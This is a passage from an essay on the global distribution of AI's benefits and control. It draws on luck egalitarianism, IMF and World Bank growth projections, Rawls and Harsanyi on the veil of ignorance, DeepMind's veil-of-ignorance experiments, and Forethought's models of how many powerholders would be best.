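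The argument from circumstances of birth is about fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference. Luck egalitarians think it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. On this view, the lucky should help to even out people's chances. AI is a powerful way to do that, since access to technologies such as electricity has done much to make some countries rich.

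This argument has no upper limit and does not depend on what caused global inequality. One objection is that we could send money instead of sharing technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes people's opportunities for a long time afterwards, and that governments are not sending nearly enough money. Another objection is that unfairness alone creates no duty for people who did not cause it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly stand by their argument here, and they point to the argument about the world economy as a second basis for the duty. Miller's objection that calling nationality arbitrary begs the question also applies here.

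If AI enriched only Americans, a luck egalitarian would think the world had become less fair, and so worse in one respect. A utilitarian or a prioritarian would call the change an improvement, though a much smaller one than the same wealth could have produced elsewhere.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) add a reason based on risk in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. If superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a reasonable share of the benefit if all goes well. This reason should appeal even to people who think we have no general duty to help foreigners, because it treats the benefit as compensation for a danger that others imposed on her.

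All these arguments are compatible with unequal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that those who build a technology may deserve more than others, and reject only the idea that anyone is entitled to keep all the benefits.

### How the gains may divide between countries

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect AI to benefit rich countries most. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, assumed that AI raises a region's productivity in proportion to its exposure (the share of its workers in jobs that AI can affect) and its preparedness (its digital infrastructure, skills and institutions). In their more optimistic scenario, AI raises output over ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. In the less optimistic one, the figures are 1.8%, 1.2% and 0.9%.

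The gap in money is much wider than these percentages suggest. For someone with $60,000 a year, a 5.4% rise is $3,240, while for someone on $3 a day, a 2.7% rise is about $30 a year. But the gap in welfare may be narrower, or the poorer person may even gain more. With logarithmic utility, the richer person gains about twice as much welfare. At η = 2, the poorer person gains about 28 times as much as the richer one. Income inequality can therefore grow while the poor gain more welfare than the rich. An impartialist's complaint would be that a different division of the same wealth could have done more good.

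The IMF economists left out unemployment and inequality within countries, so the average gain may not reach the poorest people. They also assumed that AI would raise US productivity by at most 4.3% in ten years, which is far from a second Industrial Revolution. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where about 50 IMF staff and outside experts considered a scenario closer to one, in which AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They expected poorer countries to grow too, but thought that advanced economies, especially the United States, would capture a disproportionate share of the gains. If robots made labour costs unimportant, manufacturing could return to rich countries, and poor countries could no longer grow by exporting cheap goods. These were judgements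 made in a discussion, and the only country-by-country figures in the report come from Cerutti and colleagues.

Some countries could lose income without using much AI themselves. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) measured exposure to AI in 141 countries and found it substantially higher in rich ones. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but money sent home from Russia equals 37% of its GDP, and Russian jobs are highly exposed.

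UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years. Nearly 70% of them were in developing countries, though that share is less impressive given that most of the world's people live there. UNDP also found that two in three people used AI in some rich economies, but only about 5% did in many low-income ones.

The World Bank is more hopeful. Its economists estimate that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). They think AI could automate only 4.5% of jobs in developing economies, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. But they say the benefits depend on better electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital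 infrastructure than low-income countries, according to Georgieva's *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). The IMF's estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by nearly 4% over a decade depends on similar conditions, according to Paul's *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa’s GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed* (2026).

Global growth became more concentrated in 2026. The IMF found in October that 32 countries accounted for 95% of it, down from 54 in April, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). AI is only part of the cause. War has also raised energy prices and hurt many poorer economies.

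### Incentives and trade

The windfall example treats the $10 trillion as given, but investors would not have paid to build AI if they had expected no return because the profits would be shared equally among everyone. With logarithmic utility, the equal split loses its advantage if it shrinks the windfall by more than about 83%, and a rule that took all profits from inventors might well do that.

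However, inventors can earn a good return without keeping everything. The Chamberlens might have published their design if someone had offered them enough money for it, and they could have become rich while saving many more lives. The incentive argument supports paying the people who build AI, whatever their nationality, but it does not show that their fellow citizens should be rich too. A retired teacher in Ohio did no more to invent AI than a retired teacher in Ghana. The Ohio teacher's taxes may have helped fund the research, which would entitle her to a return on that money but not to the whole windfall.

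Trade may spread the gains even if no one deliberately shares them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. The price of using some frontier AI models has also fallen by more than 99%, according to Barhoumi and colleagues. A national programme could therefore leave foreigners much better off even if its leaders cared only about citizens. This corresponds to the case in the first world of 100 people where each foreigner gained 2 units and the national programme did better.

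Nordhaus's figure covers producers and consumers in general, though, and many of the consumers were Americans. People who can't afford a computer gain little from cheap software. The leading state can also cut off trade. Cerutti and colleagues modelled a scenario in which export controls and similar barriers halved AI's effect on productivity in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. In that scenario, AI's effect on growth was more than three times as large in the US as in low-income countries.

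### Winning first and sharing later

A leading state might say that it will share once it has won, and great wealth would make sharing cheaper. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life by spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid. Giving 0.1% would then do nearly as much good as giving 10%, so it matters most that the state gives something. They also calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay for a yearly income of $40,000 for every person alive.

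That is a serious argument for accepting a temporary concentration of wealth, but only if the sharing is likely to happen. Suppose, in the windfall example, that concentration doubles the windfall to $20 trillion, and that the leading state then either shares it equally or keeps it all. Sharing it produces 1,469 million units of welfare a year and keeping it produces 232 million, while an equal split of the original $10 trillion produces 768 million for certain. The gamble is better only if the chance of sharing is above about 43%. The chance would have to be higher still if the sharing began years later, because tens of millions of people die every year and would not benefit from wealth shared after their deaths. A separate problem is how a state with no rivals could bind itself to keep a promise to share.

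### Shares of wealth and shares of control

Wealth can be divided equally even when power is not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue only for a claim to benefit from the technology, which they distinguish from a right to a say in governing it. A generous state that controlled AI alone could send everyone an equal cheque, while a joint body of twenty rich countries could keep the whole windfall for its members.

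Bostrom and colleagues suggest that power has diminishing marginal utility too. Most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. That is a reason to give everyone some secure control over how they live. A single world power could do this by guaranteeing individual rights, but people could not enforce the guarantee if its leaders changed their minds.

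## Choosing rules for AI without knowing one's nationality

An American and a Kenyan may disagree about whether to trust a guarantee of their rights from an all-powerful United States, partly because only one of them votes there. The philosopher John Rawls proposed removing this kind of bias by asking what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they were. He designed the method for a single society and opposed extending it to a *global original position*, in which people choose rules for the whole world without knowing their nationality. Philosophers who accept the extension disagree about how a sensible person would choose in such ignorance.

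### Equal chances or the best worst case

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people meeting in an "original position" to agree on the basic rules of their society. A "veil of ignorance" hides their own wealth, talents, religion and aims from them, though they know general facts about economics and psychology. Each wants the best life she can get, but she can't tailor the rules to her own case because she doesn't know what it is. The agreement is hypothetical and binds nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls meant the thought experiment to help us discover what our own convictions about justice commit us to.

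The economist John Harsanyi had published a similar idea in the 1950s, and he restated it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). His chooser compares two societies, assuming she has the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of their *n* members. If the members' utilities are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, her expected utility is the average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. If she wants the highest expected utility, she therefore picks the society with the higher average.

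Rawls thought the people behind the veil would use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. They would choose as if an enemy would assign their places in society. He expected them to agree on equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the "difference principle", which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible.

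Harsanyi considered maximin absurd as a general rule. Suppose you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight tomorrow. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires you to take the dull job, however small the risk. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and the drug would extend her life by a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because she is worse off. Harsanyi added that people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and he saw no justification for that.

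Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. He thought it reasonable when we have little basis for estimating probabilities, when we can live with the worst outcome of the cautious option and care little about doing better, and when every other option might turn out intolerable. He later gave less weight to the condition about probabilities. In his best example, someone who would gamble away the freedom to practise her faith for a chance of more money does not take that faith seriously. The people behind the veil also choose only once, so they can't recover from a bad gamble as an investor might.

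### Peoples or persons

Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of a society, which includes its constitution, economic system and the family. People can't opt out of these institutions, which shape their prospects and even their characters. For relations between countries, he proposed a separate agreement, which he set out most fully in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Its parties represent whole peoples instead of individuals, and they don't know how large, strong or rich in resources their people is. Liberal peoples agree on the rules first. "Decent" peoples, which are not liberal but protect human rights and consult their members, then accept the same rules.

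Thomas Pogge quoted an early list of these rules in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994). Peoples must respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and not intervene in one another's affairs, and they may fight only in self-defence. No rule limits economic inequality between peoples. A state that shut down every other country's AI programme to gain sole control would violate the rules on independence and intervention. But a state that merely grew rich from AI could keep nearly all the money, as long as it helped other peoples in emergencies such as famine.

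The political theorist Charles Beitz objected to Rawls's national focus in the 1970s. He wrote that the veil of ignorance "must extend to all matters of national citizenship" (quoted in Chen 2023, *Rawls and the Global Original Position*). He argued that trade and politics had already made the world a single system of cooperation, so the principles for sharing its benefits should apply to everyone. Pogge, who also favoured a global veil, called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender or social class.

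Rawls had defended the importance of national borders by comparing them with those between American states. Pogge replied that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, but being born in Mexico rather than the United States matters a great deal. He also argued that Rawls's own delegates would want some redistribution. Pogge proposed a tax on natural resource extraction that would raise up to 1% of world output, then about $270 billion a year, for the world's poor. He thought delegates who cared even slightly about their people's standard of living would support it, whether they used maximin or looked at the average, because extra income matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. Rawls avoided this conclusion by stipulating that peoples care only about having just institutions at home. By Pogge's reasoning, the delegates would also want a modest levy on AI profits.

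Rawls rejected a global veil for two main reasons. He thought that treating everyone as a free and equal individual was a liberal idea that decent societies might not share, and he feared that a global veil would commit liberal states to a foreign policy of making every other society liberal. Chen answers that we can accept a method of choosing without accepting the principles Rawls expected it to produce, and that states can spread rights through treaties that others join freely. Chen also finds the idea of free and equal persons in the constitutions of leading states from several civilisations. Constitutions are weak evidence of what officials or citizens believe, since dictatorships often have admirable ones. But a person need not be a liberal to object to rule by another country, so Rawls's worry matters less for the control of AI than for an issue like freedom of religion.

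### A choice between one power and shared control

An example with invented numbers shows how the two decision rules apply to AI. Under one-power control, the 4% of humanity who are citizens of the leading state each get 100 units of welfare, and everyone else gets 20. Under shared control, there is a 90% chance that everyone gets 40 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0, perhaps because the states fail to agree on how to stop a dangerous system.

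Someone who doesn't know her nationality and uses Harsanyi's rule has a 4% chance of being a citizen of the leading state. Her expected welfare is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 20 = 23.2 under one-power control and 0.9 × 40 = 36 under shared control, so she chooses shared control. Someone who uses maximin compares the worst outcomes, 20 under one-power control and 0 under shared control, and chooses one-power control.

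The second result should make us suspicious of maximin. The same person would still choose one-power control if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, or if the leading state left foreigners with 1 unit each. As in the Chicago job example, maximin lets a very small risk of disaster decide the choice, though here the disaster would affect the whole world.

Both results depend on the assumptions:

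| Change to the example | Expected welfare, one power | Expected welfare, shared | Choice with equal chances | Choice with maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 36 | Shared | One power |
| Catastrophe has a 50% chance under shared control | 23.2 | 20 | One power | One power |
| Foreigners get 35 under one power | 37.6 | 36 | One power | One power |
| One-power control has the same 10% risk of catastrophe | 20.9 | 36 | Shared | Tie |
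| One-power control has a 5% chance of a tyranny that leaves foreigners with −10 | 21.8 | 36 | Shared | Shared |

With equal chances, sharing is better as long as its risk of catastrophe is below 42%. At the original 10% risk, sharing is better as long as the leading state gives each foreigner less than about 33 units. If the leading state's citizens were 17% of humanity, as China's are, expected welfare under one-power control would be 33.6, almost as high as under sharing.

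Maximin favors control by one power only if the worst outcome of that control is less bad than the worst outcome of shared control. That is hard to believe, because a dominant state could lose control of its own AI systems, and its leaders could turn on foreigners or their own citizens. Even a tiny chance of an equally bad outcome would produce a tie, and a tiny chance of a worse one would make maximin favor sharing.

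A follower of Rawls could favor either shared control or one-power control, depending on whether she tries to avoid the worst event, such as a catastrophe, or the worst position in society. The difference principle compares positions. Under shared control everyone has the same position, with an expected welfare of 36, while the worst position under one-power control has an expected welfare of 20. Someone who applied maximin to positions would therefore choose sharing.

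Rawls's conditions for using maximin help decide whether the cautious choice is reasonable. If 20 units means a comfortable life with secure rights, a person could find it acceptable, and it makes sense for her to refuse to risk a catastrophe for another 20 units. If it means living at a foreign government's discretion, she may find that intolerable too, and then neither option is safe. A single number also does not show the difference between income and liberty. Rawls gave basic liberties, including equal political rights, priority over wealth, and foreigners would have no vote under one-power control even if it made them rich.

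Some rules fall between these two. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose view Weithman (2025) criticises in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, allows people to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. For example, a cautious person might count what she is certain to get in full and multiply any further gain by the square of its probability. Under one-power control, she is sure of 20 units and has a 4% chance of 80 more, which gives 20 + 0.0016 × 80 = 20.1. Shared control gives 0.81 × 40 = 32.4. She would choose shared control unless its risk of catastrophe were above about 29%. Weithman rejects Buchak's assumption of equal chances, but the calculation shows that even fairly strong caution need not lead to the same choice as maximin.

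Rawls's delegates of peoples might be even less willing to accept one-power control. A delegate with an equal chance of representing each of 200 countries has a 0.5% chance of representing the leading one, so one-power control would give the average member of her people an expected 20.4 units. But it isn't clear that delegates would reason from expected values. In *Rawls on International Justice* (2001), Pogge asks whether they use maximin or some other rule.

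### What people choose in experiments

Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people could choose principles for AI from behind a veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants recruited in the UK. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants thought they were human. Members' fields had different numbers of trees, so some members could expect a much larger harvest than others.

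Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richest fields, or it could help the members who were worst off. One group chose before learning which field was theirs, and the other chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. The study had only 239 participants, so the plausible range was wide, from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, each with about 890 participants, found ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. One of the larger studies replaced written descriptions of the harvest with a game in which participants moved a figure around the fields.

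Many people also stood by their choice when it no longer suited them. After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would want next time. In the second study, some participants chose to help the worst off, benefited from that choice, and then received a rich field. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had not.

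Weidinger and colleagues attribute the choices mainly to concern for fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people may mention fairness to justify a choice they made for another reason. The veil still had an effect in a fourth study, where participants knew that the other members were bots, so it's hard to see who could have been treated unfairly. The researchers found no significant effect in a fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts. The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore have caused part of the effect.

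The experiments provide little evidence about nations. The veil hid which field participants had but not their country, which was the same for all of them. No participant had built or owned the assistant, or could use it to control the others. Helping the worst off meant the group harvested fewer trees, but it didn't risk the whole harvest. The results therefore bear on how to share AI's benefits among people with equal claims to them, and hardly at all on who should control it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* itself predicted that people behind the veil would choose different principles for different forms of AI, and a harvesting assistant is very different from a system that could let one state dominate the others. A closer test would let one player own the assistant and make sharing it risky.

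PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as hoping for replications in other regions and cultures. None with human participants seems to have appeared. The nearest later work is *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), in which Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated an older veil-of-ignorance experiment with AI agents in place of people. In the original, by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups had to agree on a principle for dividing income before they learned which income class they would be in. The most popular principle among the human groups was to maximize total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off. The AI groups preferred it too, by a much larger margin. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer their participants this compromise, so we don't know how many would have preferred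 it to prioritizing the worst off.

Choices by AI agents are poor evidence about people, because the agents learned from human writing that includes a great deal about Rawls. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a language model might still come closer than a person to Rawls's imagined chooser, because it has no fixed position in society to protect. But Deck and colleagues found that the agents' judgements depended on the model and also on the language of the agents' descriptions, which means the agents were not choosing from outside every culture.

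### Objections to a global veil

Rawls's principles are for people who share institutions, and the world has no common constitution or tax system. Leif Wenar and Amy Eckert, in defences of Rawls that Chen discusses, point out that states make and carry out international agreements, so it seems natural for states or peoples to choose the rules. This is a serious objection to a global difference principle, which would need institutions to measure and correct inequalities between billions of people. It is much weaker when the choice is about who controls transformative AI. Control by one power would itself create an institution that nobody could leave and that shaped everyone's prospects, the features that made the basic structure important to Rawls. Anyone planning such control can therefore hardly object that the people subject to it don't yet share institutions.

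Another objection is that the veil hides relationships that matter. Someone who thinks she owes more to her compatriots will say she can't work out her duties without knowing who they are. *Justice After Identity* adds that people's social identities can reveal harms that are invisible from an abstract standpoint. A person from a former colony, for instance, may hear a promise of benevolent rule differently from someone who knows only general facts about politics.

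However, the people behind the veil know that most of them will love their families and care about their countries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle that required us to care no more for our loved ones than for billions of strangers would fail Rawls's test of stability, because people would not keep to it. The people behind the veil could therefore let every government favour its citizens when it spends their taxes. They would have much less reason to let every government try to dominate the rest, because at most one can succeed, and someone who doesn't yet know which country she will love should expect it to be among the losers.

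The chapter on justice in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5* accepts that the veil of ignorance, used alone, leads us to ignore too much of the real world, but defends it as a check on bias. An official who believes that her country's dominance would benefit everyone can ask whether she would still support it if she had a 96% chance of being a foreigner. If her answer changes, her confidence probably depended on the country being her own.

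A further objection to Harsanyi's version is that it adds nothing to utilitarianism. The figure of 23.2 is the average welfare of 100 people, 4 of them citizens of the leading state. Harsanyi acknowledged in a footnote that assuming equal chances can express the moral principle that everyone's interests have equal weight. Someone who denies that officials must give everyone equal weight can therefore refuse to imagine equal chances for the same reason. The veil illustrates the impartialist's premise but does not give a partialist an independent reason to accept it.

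The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a more technical doubt about the units. Harsanyi measured utility by people's choices between gambles. On this scale, a life worth 40 lies a quarter of the way from 20 to 100 if a person would trade it for a gamble with a 25% chance of 100 and a 75% chance of 20. Sen and Weymark argued that Harsanyi had not shown that such numbers measure how well someone's life goes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the numbers could fail to match. If Sen and Weymark are right, comparing 36 with 23.2 shows which arrangement a rational gambler would choose, but not which contains more welfare, and the impartialist argument against national priority is about welfare.

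## Expected global welfare under one power and under shared control

The example of a choice behind the veil used fixed numbers for how well a leading state would treat foreigners, but nobody knows those numbers in advance. Whoever ends up controlling transformative AI might use it to benefit everyone, one country or only themselves, and a comparison of one-power and shared control has to allow for this uncertainty.

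### One draw or many

A power is "good" here if it gives everyone's interests equal weight and acts accordingly. Let *s* be the share of the world's power in good hands, and let *V*(*s*) be the value of the future that results. We can set the scale so that *V* is 1 if good powers control everything and 0 if they control nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that one potential ruler in ten is good. If a single random ruler gets all the power, there is a 10% chance of a future worth 1 and a 90% chance of a future worth 0, so the expected value is 0.1. If very many random rulers share power equally, good rulers will hold almost exactly 10% of it, and the future will be worth *V*(0.1). Good rulers hold 10% of the power on average in both cases, but the variance is higher with a single ruler because they then hold either all of it or none.

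Whether variance is harmful depends on the shape of *V*. If *V* is a straight line, *V*(0.1) is 0.1 and the two arrangements are equally good. If *V* is concave, so each further bit of power in good hands adds less value than the one before, sharing is better. With *V* = √*s*, sharing is worth √0.1 = 0.32, about three times as much as one random ruler. If *V* is convex, so each further bit adds more than the one before, one random ruler is better. With *V* = *s*², sharing is worth 0.01, a tenth as much as one random ruler.

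Officials who want their own state to take control don't think of that state as a random draw. On the square-root assumption, if the average power has a 10% chance of being good, they need to believe that their state has at least a 32% chance. If the average were 50%, they would need to believe it has at least a 71% chance.

Sharing can also end in war. If *c* is the probability of a conflict that leaves a future worth 0, sharing is worth (1 − *c*)√*s*. In the example, that is 0.28 when *c* is 10%, 0.25 when it is 20%, and 0.16 when it is 50%. One random ruler is better only if *c* is above 68%. But a bid for sole control can cause a war too. If *r* is the chance that the bid ends in ruin, the bid is better than sharing only if the probability that the state making it is good exceeds (1 − *c*)√*s*/(1 − *r*). With *c* and *r* both at 20%, the threshold is 32% again.

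All these figures assume a great many powers. If only a few share control, there is a good chance that none of them is good:

| Number of independent powers with equal shares | Expected value if *V* = √*s* and one power in ten is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.31 |

The argument from variance gives only modest support to joint control by the United States and China alone. With two powers, a 27% chance of ruinous conflict would cancel the advantage of shared control over a single ruler chosen at random.

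MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warned that if few people hold power, the correct moral views are less likely to be among theirs. In a discussion of that essay in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a reader called OscarD replied that a small random group is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people with the correct views, so concentrating power only increases the variance in the share of power such people hold. This is bad if the value of the future is concave in that share. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had meant to make.

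### Why a little good power might go a long way

One reason to expect a concave *V* is that money has diminishing marginal utility. If AI made the world rich enough, a good power with a tenth of the wealth could end extreme poverty everywhere.

Another reason is *moral trade*, a bargain between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values. Ord named the practice in *Moral Trade* (2015). In his example, Victoria, who cares most about animals, makes a bargain with Paul. She agrees to give 1% of her income each year to a cause she cares about much less, and what Paul does in return roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

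In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) had already applied the idea to struggles for power. Groups with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from fighting until one of them wins everything. If two groups each have a 50% chance of winning, but their aims differ enough for a compromise to give each 80% of what it wants, both should prefer the compromise, even if the fight itself would use no resources and do no damage.

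Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the longer essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, compares such bargains to collecting Roman coins. A multimillionaire who badly wants every coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. A small group that wants joy to spread as widely as possible could likewise get nearly everything it wants if the majority mainly wants a pleasant life in our own galaxy. The majority would take the Milky Way and leave the rest to the small group. States on Earth could make similar bargains. For example, a state that wants the grandest cities in the world has little to compete over with a state that wants nobody anywhere to die of a curable disease.

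Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI would help parties bargain, since it could find deals people overlook and make contracts nobody can break. But each party needs something to offer. A state that had disarmed all its rivals would not need their consent, so it would bargain with them only out of generosity.

Trade works best when people want different things or limited amounts, and badly when each party always wants more of the same resources, because whatever one gains the other loses. This problem may grow as people get richer, since the wants that remain after their ordinary ones are satisfied may be unlimited. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some people may collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. Agreeing about what is important does not always help. Two groups that care only about worship, but worship different gods, have less to trade with each other than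 either has with a group of environmentalists.

If bargaining is easier before people want everything, it is better to bargain early. According to Forethought, people might now settle for a good supply of things whose value to them falls quickly as they get more, but they might be much harder to satisfy after AI has made them very rich.

### Shared goods and national goods

In a second kind of bargain, everyone gives up some private spending to pay for something they all value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person wants some ordinary comforts, cares a lot about a private project such as making copies of themselves, and cares very slightly about a shared good such as new societies full of flourishing people.

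A single ruler with these preferences would spend $400 on comforts, the rest of the $100 trillion on the private project, and nothing on the shared good. If 10 billion people had equal shares but couldn't coordinate, they would also spend nothing on the shared good. But if they could bind one another to contribute, they would spend $99 trillion on it, because every dollar a person gave up would bring another $10 billion of spending on something that person values.

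Dividing up power is not enough, and in some versions of the example it does harm. If private projects have diminishing returns, one ruler pays for more of the shared good than 10 billion people who can't coordinate, because one person's private wants run out sooner. The benefit of coordination also disappears if people always give away the same fraction of their income, as many seem to do today. Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed under governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods. Rival states are closer to the people who can't coordinate, because they can't tax one another. A joint body could coordinate by collecting contributions from its members.

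Even people who can coordinate may prefer to do so with their compatriots. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone, and so would rather make a deal with a billion fellow nationalists than with 10 billion people around the world. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so a worldwide deal has about 25 times as many contributors as an American one. By the same reasoning, an American would prefer the national deal only if she valued national goods more than about 25 times as much as universal ones. In this model, a mild preference for one's own nation would therefore not stop people from cooperating across borders, provided that some institution could hold everyone to the deal.

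### Threats and vetoes

When several powers bargain, they can also threaten one another. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his values than if she had never existed. If he pays, she spends the money on things he thinks worthless. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

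Carried-out threats do the most damage if producing harm takes fewer resources than producing an equal amount of good. In the example where sharing is worth 0.32, good powers produce that value with 10% of the world's resources. If carrying out threats does five times as much harm per unit of resources as good powers do good, using 2% of the world's resources on threats would cancel all of the 0.32.

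Moorhouse made the related point, in reply to OscarD, that moral views on which good things have diminishing value tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that the quantity of bad things might also grow with the number of people who can cause them. So a concave *V* for goods is not enough to show that sharing is better. A single ruler has no one to bargain with and so no reason to make threats of this kind, though rulers have tortured people for many other reasons.

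Sharing by majority vote has a different weakness. If the majority can ban whatever it dislikes, good powers with 10% of the votes may achieve nothing, and *V* stays near 0 until they have half. A random ruler with a 10% chance of being good would then be better than sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a ban to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might see as banning the best things money can buy. Secure minority rights would remove much of this problem by leaving good powers free to use their own share.

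MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will have only about 5–10% of the value it could have, even with trade. He leaves the risk of astronomical suffering out of this estimate. He still thinks trade is the most likely way to reach a near-best future.

### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) examines how many people need to hold power for at least one to have excellent values. In its main model, people divide the resources of space after AI has transformed the economy. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers", the great majority, want a good life in or near our galaxy and care little about the rest. Bodhisattvas and rivals can therefore buy the distant galaxies cheaply,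 and the value of the future is the fraction of those galaxies that bodhisattvas get.

Let *p* be the chance that a random person is a bodhisattva, *q* the chance that the person is a rival, and *N* the number of powerholders. The chance that at least one of the *N* is a bodhisattva or a rival is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. When there is at least one, bodhisattvas get an average share of *p*/(*p* + *q*). The expected value is therefore

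*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*).

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is 0.0001 with a single powerholder, 0.091 with a thousand, 0.432 with ten thousand and 0.5 with a million. Beyond that, adding powerholders makes the result more predictable but no better on average.

Forethought estimates that somewhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva. It multiplies guesses about the share of people with a strong commitment to doing good (0.1–50%), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10–50%), and the share of those who begin with the right intuitions (1–100%). If rivals are about as common, adding more people to those who hold power keeps bringing benefits until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

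Diversity may also improve people's thinking. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obedient AI systems may never hear a good objection. Forethought expects most of this problem to disappear with 10 to 100 powerholders who disagree and talk to one another. It might take about 10,000 powerholders to include people who will champion rare but important values. The benefits for funding shared goods continue up to about a million powerholders.

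A larger number becomes dangerous if any one person can ruin everything. Forethought adds "destroyers", whose presence reduces the value of the future to zero, perhaps because they want to spread through space as fast as possible or would threaten a universal catastrophe to get their way. If *d* is the chance that a random person is a destroyer, the expected value becomes

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × ((1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*).

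The table keeps bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One person in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.432 | 0.428 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.184 |

With these numbers, the best size is about 27,000. If destroyers are as common as bodhisattvas, the best size falls to about 5,500, and the expected value at that size is only 0.19. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, which makes the best size about 10,000. It also thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to do so much damage, because the others would see the danger and take precautions.

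Overall, Forethought estimates that the optimal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It warns that this result is very sensitive to its guesses. The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to bring worse people to power. Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum is higher than the models suggest.

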